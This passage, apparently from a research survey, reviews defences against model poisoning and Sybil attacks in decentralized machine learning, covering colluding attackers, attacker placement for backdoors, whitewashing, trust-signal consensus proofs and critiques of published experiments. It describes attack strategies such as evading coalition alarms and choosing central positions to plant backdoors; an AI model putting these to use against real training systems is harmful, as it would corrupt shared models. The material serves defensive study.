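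Bouhaddi and Adi (2025), in *Robust Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning Against Poisoning Attacks*, measured how well a distance-based score works as the coalition of attackers grows. They simulated 50 peers with about four neighbours each, learning to read handwritten digits from uneven data over 200 rounds. Each peer computed the median of its neighbours' models and scored each neighbour by its model's distance from that median, relative to the spread of the distances. It then combined this score with the neighbour's past reputation, which had 70% of the weight.

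Bouhaddi and Adi followed one target peer and recorded how many of its malicious neighbours it detected. With the distance score alone, the peer detected more than 65% when there was a single attacker, 42% when 40% of its neighbours colluded, and 18% when all of them did.

Their full defence adds an alarm for coalitions. A peer raises it when three things are true at once:

- the neighbours' updates are unusually alike;
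- more than 60% of the neighbours have a reputation of at least 0.8;
- the peer's loss on its own data is still high.

It is suspicious when a peer's trusted neighbours all agree but its own model does badly, although any one of these signs could be innocent. The peer then gives its own model 95% of the weight for ten rounds and gradually restores its neighbours' weight if its loss falls. With this addition, detection stayed above 90% in all the scenarios, including one where attackers came and went during training.

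Bouhaddi and Adi do not report how often the full defence flags honest neighbours, so the 90% is hard to interpret. The alarm concerns the whole neighbourhood, and a peer that suspected everyone would detect every attacker. Their score formula could also flag honest neighbours by mistake, because in a large model these are often almost the same distance from the median. For example, distances of 9.5, 10, 10 and 10.5 have a standard deviation of only 0.35, and the formula would give all four neighbours a score of almost zero.

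A coalition that knows about the alarm can evade it by varying its members' updates slightly so that they no longer look unusually alike, or by planting a backdoor, which leaves the victim's loss low.

Colluding attackers also gain by pooling what they know. *DMPA* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes several of Sentinel's developers, describes an attack in which malicious peers compare their own models to work out a harmful direction, without seeing any honest model. The researchers tested it with ten peers, four of them malicious, with equal data and ten rounds of training. The table shows the honest peers' average F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, on small colour photographs. A lower score means a more damaging attack.

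| Rule for combining models | All connected: DMPA | All connected: strongest older attack | Ring: DMPA | Ring: strongest older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Median | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Krum | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

DMPA was the strongest attack in 26 of the 36 combinations of dataset, network and rule, although the paper's text describes it as the strongest throughout. No rule withstood every attack. Krum withstood DMPA best on these photographs when all peers were connected, but on handwritten digits in the same network DMPA reduced it to 0.01.

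The median failed even though each honest peer compared six honest models with four malicious ones. If the four malicious values for a parameter all lie below the six honest ones, the median of the ten falls between the two lowest honest values. For normally distributed honest values, that is about 0.95 standard deviations below the honest average. An error of this size can recur in every parameter and every round despite the honest majority.

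None of these rules keeps a record of past behaviour, so the experiment does not show how well trust scores would work. It does suggest that a median is an unsafe reference point for scoring when attackers make up close to half the group. Comparing each neighbour with the peer's own model, or testing it on the peer's own data, keeps the attackers from controlling the reference point. If every neighbour is malicious, though, no defence can do better than the local-only baseline.

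### Where the attackers sit

The same number of attackers can do very different amounts of damage depending on their positions in the network. Gabrielli and Tolomei measured this over 30 rounds in six kinds of network, each with 50 peers, five of them malicious, and an average of about four to five links per peer. They scored a group of attackers by the total averaging weight that honest peers would give it over all of training, directly and through intermediaries. Scoring every possible group is practical only in small networks, so they built up a high-scoring group one attacker at a time, then swapped members for other peers as long as the score rose. The search requires only the network and its averaging weights, so an attacker can do it without any training, and so can a defender who wants to know which peers most need protection.

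In a network with a densely connected core and a sparse edge, a backdoor worked on 17% of triggered images when the attackers' positions were random and on 61% when this search chose them. In a ring of small, fully connected groups, where all peers have a similar number of links, the success rates were 39% and 44%. Placement therefore matters most in networks that depend on a few hubs, but networks with evenly distributed links are also vulnerable.

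Gabrielli and Tolomei then attacked BALANCE on two networks from its original evaluation, each with 20 peers, four of them malicious. Moving the four attackers from their original positions raised backdoor success from 39.2% to 99.8% on a random network and from 16.0% to 82.4% on a ring. On a ring, four attackers in a row have only two honest neighbours, while four spread out have eight. In some cases the backdoor succeeded more often with BALANCE than with plain averaging. They suggest that the filter can shift influence towards malicious models that pass it.

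These results are weaker evidence about BALANCE at its default settings. Gabrielli and Tolomei let a peer accept models that differed from its own by up to 150% of its own model's length at the start of training and 91% at the end, while the defaults are 30% and 11%. An all-zero model, which always differs by exactly 100%, would have passed for the first four fifths of training. However, a model with a backdoor is trained almost normally and may stay close to honest ones, so a tighter limit might not have stopped it.

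According to Donev's summary, Syros and colleagues planted a backdoor by compromising only 5% of peers, chosen for their central positions in the network, without reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs.

A single attacker can also cut one peer off. Raynal and colleagues had the attacker cancel out everything one victim received from its neighbours, while sending the other peers harmless averages. On a grid-like network with clipping, the victim's accuracy fell to between 9% and 15%. The other peers reached 49% to 62%, compared with 84% to 87% without the attack, partly because they had lost the victim's data. Their accuracy was lower, at 35% to 43%, when the victim was the only link between two halves of the network.

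Adding links between honest peers weakens all of these attacks, because each neighbour then has a smaller share of the average. Raynal and colleagues found that a ring suffered most and a fully connected network least when the attacker's links were held constant. Adding links also increases communication. With 100 peers, a fully connected network sends 9,900 models per round, compared with 200 on a ring.

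Trust scores do not solve the placement problem, because each score belongs to the neighbour that delivered an update, which may not be where the poison originated. When a backdoor passes through honest peers, the next peer receives it from neighbours with excellent records. Lowering their scores would penalise honest peers and would not affect the reputation of the attacker several links away.

### Leaving and coming back

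The Beta score starts new peers at 0.5, so a peer with a lower score gains by leaving and rejoining under a new name. Security researchers call this whitewashing. Rejoining would multiply the weight of an attacker with a score of 0.045 by about eleven.

Letting nodes rejoin freely also weakens the limits on on-off attacks. If an attacker could take a new name every round and poison each time, its score would be 0.33 each round, even after the bad verdict for that round. Over 100 rounds, its influence under soft weights would be 39, three times that of the best on-off schedule in the earlier table. With a cut-off at 0.5, it could behave well for two rounds, poison in the third and start again under a new name, which would raise its influence from 8.7 to about 21.

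The simplest remedy is to give newcomers a lower starting score, for instance by assigning them some bad evidence that fades as usual. The table shows how long an honest newcomer takes to earn trust if it never fails the test.

| Starting score | Bad evidence at the start | Good rounds to reach 0.5 | Good rounds to reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 4 | 35 |
| 0.045 | 20 | 28 | 72 |

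Only the setting in the last row removes the whole advantage of rejoining, because a newcomer starts with the same score as a caught attacker. But in a training run of 50 rounds, an honest newcomer would spend more than half the rounds with a score below 0.5. Other peers would learn little from its data during those rounds, although it could still learn from theirs. Starting at 0.2 is a reasonable compromise if peers rarely join late.

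If all peers start together and give each other a score of 0.2, a rule that divides each score by the total still gives them equal weights, but a cut-off at 0.5 excludes everyone for the first three rounds. A network can avoid this by starting its founding members at 0.5 and applying the lower score only to later arrivals.

Jia and colleagues keep 0.5 as the starting score but bar new identities from coordinating the averaging or taking part in the most important votes for their first 100 cycles. The system also tracks how much evidence supports each score and keeps peers with fewer than about ten interactions out of sensitive operations. These rules protect decisions about which model to accept, but a newcomer's updates still enter the average. At a score of 0.5, those updates get nearly 60% of the weight given to updates from a proven peer with a score of 0.85.

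### Many identities at once

In a Sybil attack, one attacker takes part under many names at once. Suppose a peer has four trusted neighbours, each with a score of 0.857. A newcomer with a starting score of 0.5 gets 13% of the weight. If an attacker joins under ten names and the peer accepts all ten as neighbours, they get 59% in total. With a starting score of 0.045, they would get 12%.

Scores alone cannot fix this, since a hundred identities with a score of 0.045 each would again hold more than half the weight. A peer can instead reserve a fixed share of the weight, say 10%, for all newcomers together, however many there are. The attacker then holds at most 10% until some of its identities have earned trust. However, honest newcomers have to share that 10% with the fake ones, so one honest newcomer among ten fake ones would get less than 1% of the weight.

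A peer can also limit how easily newcomers become neighbours. In Jia and colleagues' system, each machine keeps a list of contacts, and a newcomer can replace someone on a full list only if its score is at least 0.15 higher. A newcomer with a score of 0.5, for example, can replace only contacts whose scores have fallen to 0.35 or below. This rule protects established relationships but also makes it harder for honest newcomers to join. *MultiRepFL* therefore adds a mechanism that gives newcomers a real chance of selection, so that the system does not keep choosing participants who already have high reputations.

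Jia and colleagues tested Sybil attacks on votes over whether to accept a new model, with 1,000 honest machines and up to 300 fake identities. With 300 fakes, votes weighted by reputation gave the right answer 84.2% of the time. Two alternatives did worse:

- **Proof of work**, in which each new identity must first solve a computing puzzle, gave the right answer 62.8% of the time. The puzzle took five seconds of processor time, so 300 identities would cost an attacker 25 minutes on one processor. A harder puzzle would deter more attackers but would also shut out honest peers with weak devices.
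- **Stake**, in which each vote counts in proportion to a deposit, gave the right answer 47.6% of the time. The deposits in this test were fixed at the start and did not change with behaviour, so a scheme that confiscates the deposits of misbehaving peers might do better.

Reputation's advantage depends on fake identities having no record. If an attacker's fakes all train honestly until their scores match those of the honest machines, 300 fakes would hold 23% of the votes. About 500 would hold a third, which is enough to threaten this kind of voting.

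Requiring a stake puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because they need something to deposit before they have contributed anything. The robot swarm of Pacheco and colleagues avoids this by giving each robot its first tokens for free, which is safe when the owner decides which robots join. In an open network, free tokens would help Sybil attackers, because every new identity would bring enough tokens for four more submissions.

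The most reliable remedy is to check who is behind each identity, and *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a system that does this. An attacker in its threat model can create any number of accounts and make their updates identical, slightly different or close to honest ones. A registry on a shared ledger does not authorise these accounts, and the system discards their updates. Disguising the updates does not help because the check does not depend on what they look like.

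An identity check suits a group of hospitals that already know one another, but it excludes volunteers who cannot or will not prove who they are. It also lets whoever runs the registry decide who participates, which brings back some of the central control that decentralized learning was meant to remove. A verified hospital cannot escape a bad score by rejoining under another name, but it can still poison the model, either on purpose or because someone has broken into its systems.

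## What has been proved, and on what assumptions

Most of the evidence for trust scores comes from experiments. The strongest proofs come from research on networks of robots and sensors that agree on a number by repeated averaging. These proofs assume that each message comes with some evidence about its sender that is separate from the message's content. DMTT's theorems apply to model training itself, but they take the amount of weight that malicious peers receive as given.

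### A trust signal with every message

Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, model this evidence as a random signal $\alpha$ that comes with every message, the same kind of trust reading that Akgün and colleagues use for one-way links. It lies between 0 and 1, and averages more than one half for honest neighbours and less for malicious ones. The receiver trusts a neighbour as long as the running total

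$$S_n=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\alpha_k-\tfrac12\right)$$

is not negative.

Suppose an honest neighbour's signals average $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. Then $S_n$ averages $n\varepsilon$, and the receiver makes a mistake only if the signals fall short of their average by more than $n\varepsilon$ in total. Let $X_k$ be the shortfall of signal $k$. It averages 0 and varies over a range of length 1 at most. For any $\lambda>0$, if the signals are independent,

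$$P\Bigl(\sum_k X_k>n\varepsilon\Bigr)\le e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}\prod_k \mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda X_k}\le e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon+n\lambda^2/8}$$

The first step is Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative exceeds a value with a probability of at most its average divided by that value. The second is Hoeffding's lemma, which limits the average of $e^{\lambda X_k}$ to $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda=4\varepsilon$, which gives

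$$P(\text{mistake after } n \text{ messages})\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

The same bound holds for trusting a malicious neighbour whose signals average $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$.

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is 0.37 after 50 messages and 0.018 after 200. Halving the margin quadruples the number of messages needed, so with $\varepsilon=0.05$ it takes 800 messages to reach 0.018. The true error rate is usually much lower than the bound. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a signal that is always 0 or 1, the noisiest possible case, the receiver misjudges an honest neighbour about 6% of the time after 50 messages. Yemini and colleagues also derive tighter bounds for signals whose variance is known.

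### Agreement when most peers are malicious

Without such a signal, honest peers are guaranteed to agree only if the number of malicious peers is less than half the network's connectivity, which is the number of separate paths between peers. A ring has two separate paths between any two peers, so it tolerates no malicious peers. DFL-C, which relies on votes, needs more than two thirds of its peers to be honest.

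Yemini and colleagues remove the limit on the number of malicious peers. Each peer judges each neighbour by that neighbour's own signals, so malicious neighbours can't outvote honest ones, however many there are. The error bounds for successive rounds add up to a finite total, which implies that from some round on, every honest peer trusts all its honest neighbours and none of the malicious ones. Repeated averaging then brings the honest peers to a common value, provided they can still reach one another without passing through malicious peers. In a ring, this condition holds with one malicious peer but fails with two that are not next to each other, because they split the honest peers into separate groups.

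The theorem guarantees that the honest peers agree, but not that they agree on the right value. Malicious values that entered the averages before the mistakes stopped can shift the result permanently. To limit the shift, peers can collect signals for a while before they start averaging. They also ignore any value outside a known range, which limits the harm from a single message, as a cap on update size does.

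Yemini and colleagues prove a bound on the shift that shrinks exponentially with the waiting time but starts out very large. Their simulations had 15 honest peers with values between −5 and 5, average trust signals of 0.55 for honest peers and 0.45 for malicious ones, and waiting times of up to 150 rounds. With 15 malicious peers and 90% confidence, the bound after 150 rounds is in the millions, although two values between −5 and 5 can differ by at most 10. It falls below 10 only after almost 3,000 rounds. Many of the training runs described earlier lasted 50 rounds or fewer, so the theorem would give them no useful guarantee.

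### Opinions about distant peers

In 2022, Akgün and colleagues built on this result to prove that opinions about distant peers converge. Once every honest peer has classified its direct neighbours correctly, malicious peers' opinions have no weight, and the honest peers that hear directly from a malicious peer Q make no error about it. Every other honest peer's error about Q becomes an average of its neighbours' errors. Because some of these errors are fixed at zero, the averaging pulls the others towards zero.

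Opinions can converge slowly in a sparse network. Suppose 20 honest peers form a ring, only one of them hears from Q, and the rest start out trusting Q. The peer on the opposite side of the ring stops trusting Q about 113 rounds after that one peer has settled on an opinion of 0. The theorem's upper bound for this network is tens of millions of rounds, because it assumes the slowest possible spread along every path. The theorem therefore proves that the opinions converge, but doesn't give a useful estimate of when.

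### Attackers who act only some of the time

The fixed threshold of one half relies on malicious peers attacking in every round. Suppose the signal averages 0.7 for an honest message and 0.3 for a poisoned one. An attacker that poisons a quarter of its messages then averages 0.6, which is above the threshold, so its total keeps growing and the receiver becomes increasingly certain that the attacker is honest.

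*Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions* (Aydın, Akgün and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed threshold with a comparison between neighbours. Each round, a peer finds the neighbour with the highest total and drops every neighbour whose total is too far below it. The allowed gap grows over time like $n^\gamma$, with $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1. Two honest neighbours have the same average signal, so their totals differ only by chance, and the difference grows roughly like $\sqrt{n}$. An attacker's total falls behind in proportion to $n$. The allowed gap therefore eventually exceeds the chance differences but not an attacker's shortfall.

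*Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (Akgün, Aydın and colleagues, 2025) lets attackers coordinate and decide when to attack based on their own past attacks. Its allowed gap is about $\sqrt{n\ln n}$. The table shows when an attacker's expected shortfall exceeds this gap for the average signals above.

| Rounds poisoned | Average signal | Fixed threshold of one half | Rounds until the shortfall exceeds the gap | Poisoned rounds by then |
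|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 0.30 | Excludes the attacker | 18 | 18 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.50 | No reliable verdict | 120 | 60 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.60 | Trusts the attacker | 650 | 160 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.66 | Trusts the attacker | 5,400 | 540 |

An attacker gets more poisoned messages through before it is excluded if it poisons rarely, as long as training lasts long enough. In a run of 100 rounds, the rule would probably catch only attackers that poison most of the time.

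Akgün and colleagues tested this rule in 2025 with 20 honest and 30 malicious peers. The honest peers excluded constant attackers after about 20 rounds, which fits the table. By round 200, they classified almost all their neighbours correctly under all four attack patterns and had nearly agreed on a value. Attackers that took longer to exclude moved that value further from the correct one.

The guarantee holds only if attackers keep attacking. With these average signals, an attacker has to poison about 420 of the first 1,000 rounds, or 1,500 of the first 10,000. The required share falls towards zero as the run gets longer. The theorem does not cover an attacker that poisons 50 rounds and then stops for good, although 50 rounds may be enough to plant a backdoor. The condition is stricter than necessary, since peers still caught the attackers in one simulated pattern where the guaranteed attack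 rate was lower than required.

The 2025 proof also contains a slip. The probability of wrongly dropping an honest neighbour has a factor of one half in its exponent, but the proof that these mistakes stop treats the factor as a constant multiplier. With the factor back in the exponent, the argument works only if the allowed gap is about 1.4 times larger. This repair is simple but more than doubles the waiting times in the table.

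### From agreeing on a number to training

*Fast Distributed Optimization over Directed Graphs under Malicious Attacks using Trust* (Dayı, Akgün and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, RP3, in which peers use the same signals to minimise the average of the honest peers' loss functions, a task much closer to model training. RP3 reaches the exact minimum however many peers are malicious, and the expected error shrinks by a constant factor per round. Dayı and colleagues note that defences which filter only the transmitted values typically guarantee reaching a point somewhere between the honest peers' separate minima.

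Early mistakes about whom to trust do less lasting harm in optimisation than when peers only have to agree on a number. Each honest peer still has its loss function, so it keeps moving towards the minimum after it has excluded the attackers. Peers agreeing on a number have only their starting values, which they cannot recover once an attacker has distorted them. To limit the damage before the attackers are excluded, RP3 confines all values to a bounded region, which grows as the trust decisions become more reliable.

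The proof requires every loss function to be strongly convex, which means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The loss functions of neural networks don't meet this condition. Training a neural network can end at many different points, so early poisoning may steer it to a worse one or leave a backdoor that honest data never corrects.

### Where the signal comes from

According to the survey *How Physicality Enables Trust* (2023), the main advantage of physical trust signals over classical results is that a network can tolerate a larger proportion of malicious participants. This gain depends on evidence that the attacker doesn't control. Yemini and colleagues take their main example from radio, where a receiver measures how strongly a transmission arrives from each direction. Transmissions from the same device have very similar patterns, so the patterns look alike if one device poses as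 ten peers. Other work uses the direction of arrival to check whether a robot is where it claims to be, and cameras can serve the same purpose.

An attacker can choose what it transmits far more easily than the path its signal takes, so radio measurements can test whether a sender is a separate device or is lying about its position. They don't test whether its model is poisoned, and a genuine device that sends a poisoned model would pass every time. Peers that communicate over the internet have no radio signal to measure.

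Model-poisoning defences usually take their evidence from the update itself, and three of the theory's conditions fail in this case. Treating each verdict from Shrestha and Joshi's screening on very uneven data as a signal gives honest updates a margin of about 0.27 above one half and malicious ones a margin of about 0.39 below it. If the theory applied and these margins held for every peer, the bound on the error after 50 rounds would be below 0.1% for both honest and malicious peers.

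The margin has to hold for every neighbour, not just on average across peers. An honest peer with rare data may fail nearly every test, and an attacker that keeps its updates within the tolerance may pass every one. In both cases, more messages make the receiver more certain of the wrong answer. The 2025 theorem lets an attacker choose when to attack, but requires each attack to lower the average signal by some minimum amount.

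**Honest peers' signals have to be independent.** A peer's data hardly change from round to round, so a test that gives the wrong result for a neighbour once will probably do so again. If 200 results for a neighbour are all wrong for the same reason, they provide no more evidence than one.

**The guarantee for outnumbered honest peers assumes that attackers cannot affect their signals.** In a test that compares neighbours with one another, three colluding attackers can break this assumption by making the one honest neighbour look like the outlier. The guarantee then fails when attackers are in the majority, which is the case it is meant to cover. Comparing neighbours with the peer's own model or data avoids this problem, but an attacker can still stay within the test's tolerance.

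Forgetting old evidence also weakens the bound. If the receiver multiplies its running total by $\rho$ each round, the bound can never fall below

$$\exp\!\left(-2\varepsilon^2\,\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\right)$$

With a forgetting factor of 0.95, the accumulated evidence is equivalent to at most 39 messages. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound on the probability of a mistake then stays above 0.45, so there is no proof that mistakes stop. Without forgetting, the receiver reacts slowly when a peer changes sides. If a neighbour is honest for 200 rounds and then turns malicious, with its expected score as far below one half as it had been above, it stays trusted for about another 200 rounds. The theorems assume that the set of malicious peers never changes, which removes the need to choose between forgetting and reacting slowly.

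### Convergence of DMTT

The theorems of Vaishnav and colleagues cover neural networks, because they do not require convex losses. They assume perfect screening at first, which means that malicious peers get no weight and the honest peers' weights are ideal. Screening may divide the network into groups, and the theorem applies to one group of $N$ peers. Let $f$ be the group's average loss and $\eta$ the training step size. Let $A$ be the expected squared length of the gradient of $f$ at the group's average model, averaged over $T$ rounds. If $\eta$ is small enough,

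$$A\le 4\,\frac{f_0-f_*}{T\eta}+2\eta L\,\frac{\sigma^2}{N}+64\,(\eta L)^2\,\frac{v^2+\sigma^2}{c^2}$$

Here $f_0$ is the starting loss, $f_*$ is the lowest possible loss, and $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. $\sigma^2$ is the noise in each peer's gradients, $v^2$ is the difference between the peers' data, and $c$ measures how quickly averaging brings their models together. The first term shrinks with more rounds, and the other two shrink with smaller steps. Decentralized training without attackers normally behaves this way.

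A small gradient means that training has levelled off, but the model may still be poor. The target is also the group's own average loss, so a peer whose screening rejects everyone else still satisfies the theorem as a group of one. The proof assumes that the weights each peer receives from all peers, including itself, add up to 1, which DMTT's score-based weights need not do. It also assumes a single training step per round, while the devices in the experiments made two passes over their data. An extension in the appendix allows several steps if the gradients are bounded.

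If the screening is imperfect, the constants in the bound grow, and an extra term appears:

$$\left(\frac{8}{\eta^2}+\frac{4L}{\eta}+\frac{48L^2}{c^2}\right)D^2,\qquad D=\Delta(R+\eta G)+\delta B$$

The largest total weight that an honest peer gives to malicious peers is $\delta$, and $\Delta$ measures how far the honest peers' weights are from ideal. The largest norm is $B$ for a malicious model and $R$ for an honest one, and $G$ is an upper bound on the size of gradients.

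More training doesn't reduce this term, and smaller steps increase it. Each round, malicious models shift an honest peer's parameters by up to $\delta B$, whatever the step size $\eta$. Honest training corrects the shift by moving the parameters by $\eta$ times the gradient, so halving $\eta$ halves the correction.

Even a tiny leftover weight makes the guarantee weak. Suppose honest models have a length of at most 10, so DMTT's size gate admits malicious models of length up to 50. If the leftover weight $\delta$ is 0.1%, the other weights are ideal and the step size is 0.01, as in the experiments, then $D$ is 0.05 and the first part of the term alone is 200. The theorem then allows an average gradient length of about 14, a bound many models would satisfy before any training. Halving the step size to 0.005 raises the first part to 800.

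Capping a malicious model's distance from the peer's own model at one normal update would make the shift shrink with the step size, and by the same reasoning, the penalty would probably no longer grow. The size gate limits only the model's length, which stays the same however small the steps are.

Vaishnav and colleagues measured a leftover weight of zero against attackers that sent heavy random noise. They do not prove that the gates keep it at zero against a carefully trained poisoned model. Such a model may also do damage without violating the bound, because $f$ measures the loss on honest peers' data. A model with a backdoor can have a gradient close to zero on those data and still misclassify every image that carries the trigger.

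## Testing a trust-based defence

A trust-based defence can fail by letting poisoned updates through, or by rejecting so many honest neighbours that the peers would do as well training alone. Most published experiments test only whether poisoned updates get through, often using attacks that almost any filter would stop.

### Random parameters among similar peers

Gholami and colleagues' 80-peer experiment used radar recordings. Each malicious peer picked its parameters at random between the smallest and largest values it had received from its neighbours. A harder version of the attack doubled that range, but the published results cover only the milder one.

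Without trust scores, the loss under attack was 1.2 and diverging. With them, the final loss was 0.18, almost 30% higher than the attack-free model's 0.14, although Gholami and colleagues describe the protected model as converging to the attack-free one. They report accuracy only for the attack-free model (90%).

Random parameters stand out because of their size. Suppose honest parameters typically have a size of 0.05 and range from −0.5 to 0.5. Values drawn uniformly from that range have a typical size of 0.29, so the poisoned model's parameter vector is almost six times as long as an honest one, and comparing it with the other neighbours' models exposes it immediately.

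The movement test would do much worse, because a new random model is no closer to a peer's old model than the previous random one was. Random models would pass about half the time, as honest models do late in training, so the scores would not separate the two. Gholami and colleagues do not say which of their two tests they used, but it was probably the comparison with the other neighbours.

### Heavy noise and false neighbour lists

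Unlike Gholami and colleagues, Vaishnav and colleagues compared their method, DMTT, with a local-only baseline. Their 100 simulated devices learned to recognise six activities from smartphone motion data. The malicious ones sent models with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10 and sent neighbour lists that named only other malicious devices.

The table shows the accuracy of the honest devices, averaged over three runs and the last 10 of 50 rounds. Random guessing would give 0.167. A dash marks a result that the paper does not report as a number.

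| Malicious devices | Training alone | DMTT | Krum | BALANCE | UBAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 0.920 to 0.923 | 0.960 at 10%, 0.936 at 30% | 0.768 to 0.887 | – | – |
| 40% to 60% | 0.919 to 0.922 | 0.880 to 0.907 | 0.734 to 0.819 | 0.537 at 40%, 0.147 at 60% | – |
| 70% | – | 0.862 | 0.805 to 0.942, depending on the run | 0.078 | – |
| 80% | 0.927 | 0.908 | 0.927 | 0.191 | 0.225 |

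DMTT performs worse than training alone when 40% or more of the devices are malicious, contrary to the abstract's claim. The paper also reports that UBAR performs worse than training alone only above 50%, so UBAR may have done better than DMTT at 40% and 50%.

The claim does hold on the second dataset, from body-worn sensors. DMTT stayed above 0.829 at every share of malicious devices, while training alone ranged from 0.873 down to 0.823. UBAR fell from 0.894 with 10% malicious devices to 0.395 with 50%, and did no better than random guessing by 70%. BALANCE never exceeded 0.170.

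At 50% malicious devices, DMTT scored 0.880 with a standard deviation of 0.018 across runs, so its shortfall of four points is probably real. At 80%, the shortfall of two points is not meaningful because the standard deviation is more than three. The devices also had very little test data. Dividing 7,352 recordings among 100 devices and holding out a fifth leaves about 15 test examples each, so the 20 honest devices at 80% have fewer than 300 between them.

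The examples used to measure final accuracy may also have influenced training. The paper divides each device's data into two parts, and its cost formula has devices try out their neighbours' models on the part that measures final accuracy. Picking the best model on those examples would inflate its score. If five models are each right 90% of the time, the best score among them on 15 examples will average about 98% by luck. DMTT averages several models instead of picking the best, so the bias should be smaller, but a fair test needs separate data for training, screening and the final measurement.

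### An attack too crude to test the scores

The noise in the DMTT experiment was so large that trust scores were unnecessary. The smartphone model has about 178,000 parameters, so noise with a standard deviation of 10 has a length of about 4,200. With common starting values, an honest model of this shape has a length of about 11. DMTT's size gate rejects any model more than five times as long as the device's own, so it would remove every poisoned model.

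This also casts doubt on the figures for BALANCE. Its distance limit in the first round would be about 3.4, less than a thousandth of the distance to a poisoned model. It should therefore have rejected the noise and, at worst, left each device training alone. An accuracy of 0.078, less than half of what guessing would achieve, suggests a problem with the settings or code used in this comparison.

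Another warning sign is that DMTT's settings hardly mattered. When Vaishnav and colleagues moved the trust threshold from 0.25 to 0.10 or 0.50, or the forgetting factor from 0.9 to 0.7 or 0.95, accuracy stayed within 0.005 of the default. The malicious devices' scores were about 0.02, so any threshold from 0.10 to 0.50 would exclude them, and the experiment doesn't help in choosing one. Vaishnav and colleagues present the result as a strength, since the method needs no careful tuning.

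### Defences that amount to training alone

With 80% malicious devices, Krum matched the local-only baseline exactly in every run. Vaishnav and colleagues attribute this to Krum picking a single honest neighbour, from which the device gained almost nothing. Krum more likely kept picking the device's own model, because averaging with a neighbour would normally change the result at least slightly.

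The same problem can exist even when a defence's score stays steady. In *DART*, Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2024) compared seven aggregation methods, including their own Sentinel, on ten peers with evenly spread data. On small colour photographs in a fully connected network, Sentinel's F1 score under a label-swapping attack was 66.4% with one malicious peer and 67.4% with nine. They rank Sentinel best against untargeted attacks.

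With nine malicious peers, however, the only honest one has nobody to learn from, so 67.4% is roughly what a peer reaches alone. It reached the same 67.4% under all three untargeted attacks, which supports this reading. Sentinel stopped the attack, but the peers gained nothing from working together. With one malicious peer, each honest peer had eight honest neighbours and still did no better than 67.4%, while a plain average reached 72.9%.

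DMTT's shortfall on smartphone data seems to have a related cause, which is that the way it picks and screens partners leaves devices with too few honest ones. Vaishnav and colleagues attribute its shrinking advantage to a lack of honest devices within reach, but when 50% of devices are malicious, each device still has about 25 honest ones in range and uses at most five. At that share, accuracy was 0.886 whether the limit was three partners or seven, so the devices probably accepted no more than three.

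Rerunning the experiment without the malicious devices would separate these causes. If accuracy stays low, the problem lies in how the honest devices combine their models.

### Swapped labels and a backdoor

Li and colleagues tested DFL-C with ten peers. In DFL-C, all peers agree on one set of updates and share one model. The malicious peers swapped labels, planted a backdoor or sent conflicting updates to different peers. In the comparison with BALANCE, each BALANCE peer received models from five neighbours, at most one of which was malicious.

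The table shows the accuracy of a small image classifier without malicious peers and then with peers that swap labels. DFL-C gives every honest peer the same model, so it has no separate worst case.

| Images and data | DFL-C | BALANCE, average peer | BALANCE, worst peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, even | 0.89, then 0.89 | 0.86, then 0.82 | 0.81, then 0.75 |
| Clothing, moderately uneven | 0.80, then 0.79 | 0.77, then 0.71 | 0.66, then 0.57 |
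| Clothing, very uneven | 0.69, then 0.68 | 0.63, then 0.55 | 0.47, then 0.35 |
| Colour photographs, even | 0.57, then 0.56 | 0.55, then 0.51 | 0.49, then 0.43 |
| Colour photographs, moderately uneven | 0.53, then 0.51 | 0.51, then 0.45 | 0.41, then 0.32 |
| Colour photographs, very uneven | 0.48, then 0.46 | 0.43, then 0.36 | 0.29, then 0.19 |

On very uneven clothing data, DFL-C beat the average BALANCE peer by 13 points under attack. About half of that gap existed without attackers. DFL-C combines at least seven updates per round from the whole network, while a BALANCE peer receives updates only from its neighbours, so the comparison mixes the effect of the defence with the effect of more data. Matching the two systems on traffic, or connecting all the BALANCE peers, would separate the two effects.

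The worst-peer column matters because an average can hide a peer that the attack has badly damaged. In the same row, BALANCE's average fell by 8 points and its worst peer by 12. Its best peer reached 0.69, as good as DFL-C's shared model. The table has no local-only baseline, so it does not show whether the worst peer would have done better by training alone.

Both systems kept the backdoor's success rate near zero. But when DFL-C used a plain average instead of trust scores, the success rate was clearly higher only early in training. If a backdoor fades without a defence, a low success rate with the defence is weak evidence that the defence works. Li and colleagues leave to future work how the trust scores behave under adaptive attacks and how to choose their settings.

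### Which part of the defence did the work

Most systems combine trust scores with other protections, so a good result may have little to do with the scores. Removing one part at a time shows what each contributes. In DFL-C's test with conflicting updates, a version that used a plain average instead of trust scores was about as accurate as the full system, so the agreement protocol was enough. The scores made a clear difference only when peers swapped labels.

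Shrestha and Joshi tested each part of their system in this way. In every comparison, all five methods had the same data, malicious participants, participation schedule and order of training examples. The table gives final accuracy on handwritten digits, as a mean and standard deviation over five runs, when a fifth of the participants swapped labels.

| Method | Moderately uneven data | Very uneven data | Malicious updates accepted |
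|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 72.8% ± 32.8 | 79.6% ± 17.0 | All |
| Trimmed mean | 77.5% ± 28.3 | 89.4% ± 10.4 | All |
| Weights from this round's verdict only | 98.4% ± 0.1 | 96.5% ± 1.5 | All |
| Weights from a running trust score | 98.4% ± 0.1 | 96.4% ± 1.4 | All |
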